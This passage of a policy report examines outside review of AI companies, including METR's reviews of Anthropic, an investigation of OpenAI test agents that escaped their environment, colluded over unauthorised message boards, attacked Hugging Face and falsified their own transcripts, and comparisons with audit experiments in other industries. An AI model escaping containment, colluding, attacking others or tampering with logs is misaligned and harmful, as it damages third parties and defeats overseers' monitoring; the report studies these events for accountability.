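METR's paired reviews are unusually direct evidence of influence because they show an objection, the company's revision and METR's decision to drop the objection, all within weeks. Anthropic very likely would not have corrected its survey count that spring if nobody had pointed out the mistake. But the reviews mostly document changes to what Anthropic wrote, and there is less evidence that it changed a safeguard.

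The clearest case is the exercise in which a METR researcher attacked Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. An Anthropic employee proposed the exercise separately from METR's reviews of the company's reports. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses the researcher found, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a security blog. Anthropic would probably not have fixed them as soon without the researcher's help.

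Anthropic may also have followed METR's advice on how much of its agents' work to monitor. In March, METR recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. By August, according to the same security blog, about half of the text that agents processed passed through a monitor at some point. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and Anthropic might have planned the increase anyway. An increase would still be important, and Anthropic could show whether one occurred by publishing the same measurement for both dates.

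The evidence about automated research may also have improved. METR had asked for something more informative than a survey whose lowest answer was "less than 50 percent". Mowshowitz reports that in August Anthropic gave numerical scores, from about 50 to 63 percent, for how well its models could substitute for its researchers.

Anthropic's record on protecting the chain of thought is less encouraging. In 2025, METR advised the company to avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning during training, and welcomed the steps Anthropic suggested for future models. But according to Mowshowitz, the problems Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 included repeatedly exposing that reasoning to grading pressure. If this happened after METR's advice, Anthropic agreed with the advice but failed to follow it.

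None of these reviews is known to have stopped or delayed a release. METR finished its first review of Opus 4.6 weeks after the model became available, and its second months after. OpenAI's assessors worked before the gpt-oss release, when their findings could still have stopped it, but the changes OpenAI describes were to its methods.

Under Anthropic's current policy, a review will usually come too late to affect the first decision on a risk report. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve the report before it goes to the directors and trustees. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the directors and trustees consider a report, and that it may later require this, but the executives would still have approved the report by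 then.

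## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

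OpenAI admitted the intrusion on 21 July and soon let outsiders study what the agents had done. METR could examine records of an actual incident, whereas its reviews of Anthropic had assessed arguments about what might go wrong.

### The agreement with METR

On 28 July METR proposed that AI companies log cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A day later, METR had an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion.

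Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined them on contract. The three report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of its scope and terms. This was better than in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the attack. In August, the investigators could at least state on the first page whether OpenAI had cut anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that OpenAI had cut nothing important except where the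 text noted a cut, such as some details of how it trained the main model.

The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out three other subjects from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes.

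OpenAI also chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to an internal system on the first date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. But an OpenAI team had already noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious it was, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Agents also kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

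OpenAI disclosed all of this itself, but the outside investigation's narrow dates prevented METR from examining who had missed the warning in May, and why. An accident investigator would probably want to know that most. OpenAI's own investigation, which its Safety and Security Committee was to oversee, was meant to answer that question.

Some readers thought METR should have had far more freedom. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

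### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because they kept finding that they lacked evidence. They relied mainly on transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning, and on the messages the agents had sent one another.

| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | Nothing with confidence, as they did not know how complete the records were |
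| 5–6 August | About 285 | A clearer account, but probably based on a minority of the agents' activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete account of the agreed dates |

To check whether they were missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators' transcripts covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

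During the third visit, the investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced all but one to an agent, or to a program an agent had probably written. This was good evidence that OpenAI had handed over nearly all the transcripts of agents that used the main message board. The method was less useful for detecting gaps in the messages, because OpenAI had supplied those too.

On 3 August, METR asked for a broader set of transcripts, but offered to continue without it if the report could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the data would have taken much more time. Nine days later, after reading a draft that warned of major gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back to see a fuller set. It may have finished collecting the transcripts by then. But although METR could not demand evidence, its plan to tell the public that its evidence was incomplete also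 gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

The investigators never had direct access to OpenAI's systems, and they could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although the same model powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the assistants had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

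### What the report added

Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its report. They had not seen that report in advance and did not check its claims. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had received test problems that were impossible to solve as instructed, so in that sense the answer to the question OpenAI had added was yes.

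OpenAI quoted several agents that had refused to join the attack, and observed that some ethical boundaries "could remain active". METR's figures suggest that such refusals were rare. Of 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found at most six that had considered alerting a person, and none did so.

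The agents had also tampered with their own records, which companies rely on to supervise them. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, which seem to have been small experiments. OpenAI left the tampering out of its summary for general readers. The investigators discovered it only on their third visit and would have missed it if they had stopped after two days as planned.

METR also made corrections to its report and changed some of its emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but authors without that worry might have written a harsher report.

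### What OpenAI changed

METR made no formal recommendations because the agreement did not cover OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI's changes are therefore poor evidence of METR's influence.

Before July, OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When staff receive one of the most serious alerts, they are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also watches more closely which tools its agents use, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).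 In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI attributed these steps to the incident and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It had also worked with outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike, and it would have faced enormous pressure to act even if METR had never visited. METR more plausibly affected how OpenAI explained the incident, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigation in its own report.

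### The promise of embedded assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman promised a more permanent arrangement, saying OpenAI would follow Anthropic, which had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee level" access.

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilot agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for choosing what to assess, settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices examining how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Even if the work started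 on the day of the announcement, it would not finish until late December.

Many safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of what Altman had promised. An assessor with a six-week assignment has to stay within it and can't follow a problem from one team to another as an employee can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different set of promises, the White House Accord, and did not mention what Altman had said in September. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

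### Three dismissals

After the promise but before the pilot, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

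OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It did not publish details of the violations. The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak wrote that he heard, without details and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied.
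- Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.
- Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said that the company had given her access for recruiting work and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. They asked the company to keep its promise to outside assessors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They also warned that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak. In a passage Forlini quotes, they worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside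 auditors "much more limited access and scope".

OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each of the three employees had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to discuss the firings with NPR. It may have had little to gain by speaking, since it depends on OpenAI for access and might not have known what its contacts had done elsewhere in the company.

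Korbak's and OpenAI's accounts could both be partly true. Mishandling secrets can be a good reason to dismiss someone, but a company can also use that description for a conversation that embarrassed it. To judge, outsiders would need the written policy, the alleged violations and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar cases. The worst fear expressed in the letter did not come true, because METR was among the four organisations OpenAI chose in November. The fear of narrower access looks more justified, although OpenAI might have designed the same pilot even if the three had kept their jobs.

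### What reviewers learn from staff

METR's investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI had assembled the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so METR had to ask how it had searched before it could judge what the search might have missed. Several researchers also told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. May was outside the agreed dates, so the investigators might not have found this in the records they received.

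Staff know which logs exist, which test results surprised them and which questions nobody has asked. A contract that gives a reviewer every document on a list may be of little help if the crucial document isn't on it. Rules about talking to staff therefore matter as much as formal access to files and models.

Such rules should specify in advance what employees may discuss and whom they can ask when they are unsure. Employees also need to be able to talk without a manager present, as Anthropic's volunteers could when METR contacted them privately in 2025. A vague rule is especially harmful because a cautious engineer will avoid anything that might break it. Vagueness would have this effect even if OpenAI was right to fire all three researchers, since their colleagues did not know exactly what the three had done wrong.

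OpenAI's November protocols do cover conversations with employees. The assessors could help outsiders judge whether these protections work by publishing how many people they asked to interview, how many refused and whether anyone from management attended. If far fewer people agree to talk than did in the summer, that would support the letter's warning about fear, though staff may also refuse for other reasons, such as being busy.

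Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI called in METR, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret. The case therefore can't show how a company behaves when nobody outside knows something has gone wrong. The embedded assessors would face a harder test if only a few OpenAI employees knew about a failure, because the assessors might hear of it only if one of those employees felt safe enough to tell them.

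## Experiments and statistics from other industries

Nobody has randomly assigned AI companies to different kinds of outside review. Few companies develop frontier models, the Partnership on AI is only ten years old, and each company decided when to involve outsiders. Older industries have hundreds or thousands of similar plants, so researchers can compare plants under different rules. In Gujarat, India, researchers used a lottery to decide which plants could choose their own auditors.

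### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring plants that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, for about a day each time, to measure pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to have scientific qualifications, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify dishonest auditors.

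The plants still chose and paid their auditors, and many auditors apparently did not do the work. According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use. The industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them.

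#### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them into the new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
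2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, without announcing their visits.
4. In the second year, auditors whose results were closer to the colleges' results earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

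Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. The legal limit for particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a suspicious number of reports fell just below it.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
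|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met this limit, but the independent checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them than at the plants that had hired them. Since the same firms behaved differently when their income did not depend on pleasing the plant, the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

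#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution at plants in the new system was lower by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of it was in water pollution, and the researchers could not establish a reduction in air pollution.

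Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also made the difference between the groups look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

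The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70 percent of the time. When they found pollution at no more than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time, so mildly dirty plants had little to fear from an honest auditor.

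A second experiment in the same project tested whether government inspectors could reduce pollution by visiting more often. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the project's funders, gave preliminary results. Plants in the programme received about 3.1 inspections a year instead of 1.4, and more than twice as many citations for violations, but the regulator's use of costly penalties barely increased. The estimated reduction in pollution was about half that from the new audit system and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

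#### Which change mattered

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes to the audits produced the results, because every plant in the new system received all of them. The bonuses may have contributed, since the pollution that auditors reported at these plants had been falling during the first year but jumped when the bonuses began. Something else could have changed at the same time, though the reports from the old system showed no such jump.

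The changes probably depend on one another. If an auditor receives a higher fee but expects no checks, they can keep the extra money and invent the readings. Even an auditor who expects checks has a reason to keep a reputation for leniency if plants still decide whom to hire. An AI company that paid its reviewers through a central fund but still chose them could not cite Gujarat as proof that its reviews were honest.

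Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state and adopted fixed fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. But the experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might learn to collude with the people who check them.

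### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies tried a voluntary approach after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 their trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. But members set their own targets, so a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper.

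Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox's 2000 study used the emissions data that American factories must report to the government. It covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They also estimated how much each plant would normally release, given its size and products, so that a large pesticide factory would not look bad merely because it was large.

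They found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. But companies with dirtier plants had been more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation. The members' slower progress may therefore have had nothing to do with the programme.

King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with its own earlier record. In this comparison, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and most members had belonged from the start. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that Responsible Care had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster than other companies.

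The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over these years, and non-members improved faster after the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of the benefit. The same comparison could miss part of the Partnership on AI's benefit, since companies that never joined can read its guidance and may follow it.

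#### Later studies

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for the selection problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would affect whether a company took part but would not otherwise affect how much it polluted, such as whether it had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, compared with similar plants outside the programme. The estimate would be wrong if early membership was linked to pollution for some other reason, for example if dirtier companies had always wanted more help with lobbying.

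The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods suggest that the programme made plants safer.

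Companies may have taken the advice on accidents more seriously because an explosion damages their own plant and everybody notices it. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, and a company can save money by ignoring it. Voluntary guidance for AI companies might be similarly uneven. It could help them protect their models from theft, which they already want to do, but have much less effect on harms to other people.

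#### Adding outside certifiers

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out how each company behaves. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear companies also faced less competition, which may have made them more willing to cooperate.

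Supporters of Responsible Care argued that it was improving. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), one cited a new management system and outside checks on the industry's security programme. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in helping Responsible Care. If the report was right, two academics with no authority over the industry helped to change it by analysing public data.

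From 2005 every participating chemical company needed an outside certificate. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so certification may have brought a modest improvement that the study could not detect. But in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. The chemical companies probably hired their certifiers too, an arrangement that had worked very badly in Gujarat.

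### Forums that include civil society

Responsible Care was an industry body's programme, so its record may not apply to forums that also give seats to civil society groups. MSI Integrity, a human rights organisation that grew out of work at Harvard Law School, examined such forums in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). The report drew on about a decade of research into 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies in industries such as forestry, palm oil and clothing.

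MSI Integrity looked at who governed each initiative, what its standards covered, how it monitored companies, and whether people whose rights a company had violated could get a remedy. It also looked for evidence that the initiatives had protected people. It concluded that they were not effective at holding companies accountable, protecting people from abuses or providing remedies to victims. The initiatives rarely included the affected people in their governance, and their monitoring was too weak to find many abuses. But MSI Integrity thought such forums could be useful for learning, discussion and building trust.

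Defenders of these initiatives can reply that a forum with weak monitoring may still be better than nothing where the government does not enforce its own laws. MSI Integrity did not compare similar companies inside and outside each initiative, so it could not measure the initiatives' effect on conditions. But it warned governments not to treat the initiatives as a substitute for regulation.

#### The Global Network Initiative

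The closest example in the technology industry is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist, Shi Tao. GNI's member companies promise to respect privacy and free expression when governments demand users' data or ask for content to be removed.

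Unlike the Partnership on AI, the GNI has outsiders assess its member companies regularly. Each company picks an assessor from a GNI-approved list. The assessor examines the company's policies and some real cases, such as a government's request to block a website. The GNI's board, which includes companies and their critics, reads the assessor's report, but the public sees only a summary. The board then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the GNI's principles and is improving over time.

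This gives civil society groups on the board far more detail than they could get from a company's website. But they usually have to keep the details confidential, and companies can withhold information that is legally privileged or that a government has ordered them to keep secret. Government secrecy orders became important in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how the US National Security Agency obtained data from American technology companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned from the GNI that October. It said it could no longer sign joint statements when the companies could not tell other members how the government had interfered with their security.

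The law prevented the companies from speaking, so they were not necessarily to blame, but the assessors had been unable to examine what was probably the greatest threat to users' privacy. The following January, the GNI announced that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had all complied with its principles. Anyone who read only that announcement could easily have thought users' data was safer than it was.

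### What carries over to AI

The incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors exists wherever a company chooses its own reviewer, though its strength can vary. Duflo and colleagues speculated that the large, mostly nonprofit institutions that audited Gujarat's biggest plants cared more about their reputations and had less reason to distort their findings. METR is more like those institutions than like a cheap audit firm, and it has publicly said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

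Gujarat's auditors also mainly wanted money from the plants, whereas AI reviewers such as METR mostly need access, which a central fund would not secure. Plants in the new system had to accept the auditor assigned to them, and AI reviewers would need a similar guarantee of access to be as independent as Gujarat's auditors were.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange in AI. Gujarat had several dozen audit firms that could do roughly the same job, but only a few organisations can judge whether a frontier model might sabotage its developer. Assignments might also have to last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for fields such as financial accounting, where an auditor first has to learn a client's business.

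#### Measuring the harm

The most serious difficulty is that the bonuses and repeat checks in Gujarat depended on there being a right answer. Two competent chemists who sample the same pipe should get similar results, and the law sets a pollution limit. AI evaluators have no agreed unit for measuring emotional dependence on a chatbot or the risk that a model will deceive its users. Two honest evaluators can reach different conclusions because one wrote better test questions. If a fund paid evaluators more for agreeing with a second team, it might reward them for copying the usual method instead of finding something new.

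A second reviewer could check some claims by AI companies much as they could check a pollution reading from a chimney. These include whether a safety filter was running on a particular day, what share of an AI agent's work passed through a monitor, and whether a company had fixed a security flaw. An unannounced check of every platform might have found the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters sooner, without requiring anyone to agree on how dangerous the model was.

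Researchers can study the chemical industry so closely because American factories must report their emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries, and AI has no comparable public record.

There are too few AI companies for this kind of statistics, even if their records were excellent. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's figures imply about 4.3 accidents a year for every 100 plants without Responsible Care. At that rate, five AI companies together would have roughly one accident every five years, so nobody could tell within a decade whether a new form of oversight had halved the rate. Smaller incidents are more frequent, and researchers could count more of them if companies kept the logs that METR has asked for. But a company with few small incidents might still be at risk of a catastrophe, because the two can have different causes.

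AI researchers could run experiments without waiting for more companies. A company publishes many safety claims about each model, so a funder could choose a random fifth of them for a second team to check. The funder could also randomly assign each review to a team the company picked or to one it did not pick, then compare how many serious errors each kind of team finds. This would test whether reviews of AI are more honest when the company does not choose the reviewers. Researchers would also have to track what companies changed afterwards to learn whether they behaved better, as the dirtiest plants in Gujarat did.

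## The planned industry standards authority and laws requiring outside review

A court required plants in Gujarat to admit auditors, and the regulator could close the dirtiest ones, but METR has no court order when it asks to see an AI company's records. In 2026 three leading developers began planning a body to set standards for outside testing, and California passed two laws on AI auditors. Europe already had a code of practice that calls for outside evaluation. These arrangements are too new to show whether they change what companies do, so the available evidence is their wording and the incentives they create.

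### Hassabis's proposal

The developers' plan grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for an American standards body to test the most capable models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

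The new body would set thresholds on benchmarks. Any model above them would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from and whether or not people could download it. The developer would share the model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and could also look for deception or attempts to bypass safeguards.

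At first, developers would take part voluntarily and help design the tests. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret so that no company could train a model to pass them. Developers would then need to pass these tests before releasing a frontier model in the United States.

Thirty days may be enough to run a set of tests, but METR needed about ten weeks for its first review of an Anthropic safety report. Tests before release might also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

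Other developers disagreed about how much power an outside body should have. OpenAI's federal plan, published in June 2026, would not let the evaluator block a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have this power from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

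Hassabis would wait until the tests had proved "effective and robust", but he did not say who would decide this. If the developers had a say, they could keep finding reasons to wait. But he wanted the body running before the end of the year and had heard "very positive" things from the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

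### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Almost everything else reported about the body comes from anonymous sources.

The main account is The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, from 24 September. Its sources said the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the group's tentative name and notes that The Next Web had not verified the report.

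In early December the authority still appeared to be a plan. The latest detailed accounts, from late September, describe a working group that was discussing possible leaders and had not settled who could join. Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, lists four intended functions:

- supporting tests by third parties before companies deploy a model
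- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to keep up.

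The companies had originally wanted the government involved. According to Li Jia, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia objected. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. The three companies can fairly say they didn't set out to avoid supervision, but the public would still get an unsupervised body.

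### How it compares with FINRA and the Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic already have a trade organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in July 2023 (Confino, 2023). It promotes safety research and good practice, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*.

| | FINRA | Planned authority, as reported | Frontier Model Forum |
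|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Undecided, but no law requires it | Voluntary, for frontier developers |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out | No power to fine |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry, in Hassabis's proposal | Member companies |
| Government supervision | The SEC reviews its rules and penalties | None | None |
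| Votes for outsiders | Public governors must outnumber industry governors | Not settled | No reserved seats |

FINRA's other powers depend on compulsory membership. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public, so it has to take a fine seriously. An AI developer that quit the planned authority could keep selling its models. Losing membership could still hurt the developer if large customers or insurers insisted on it, but none has publicly promised to. A power to expel members can also go unused, as it did in the first decade of Responsible Care.

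FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business largely outside their authority. An AI authority that could examine only models awaiting release could similarly miss problems in models that companies use internally.

The Forum has been most useful where its members want the same thing. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about Chinese competitors that were copying their models' outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The authority would sometimes have to do something much harder, such as announcing that one of the companies that help pay the authority's staff had released a model without proper testing.

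Someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body. This is the familiar suspicion of ethics washing. The authority could best answer it by publishing a finding that one of its founders disliked.

#### Who would have a vote

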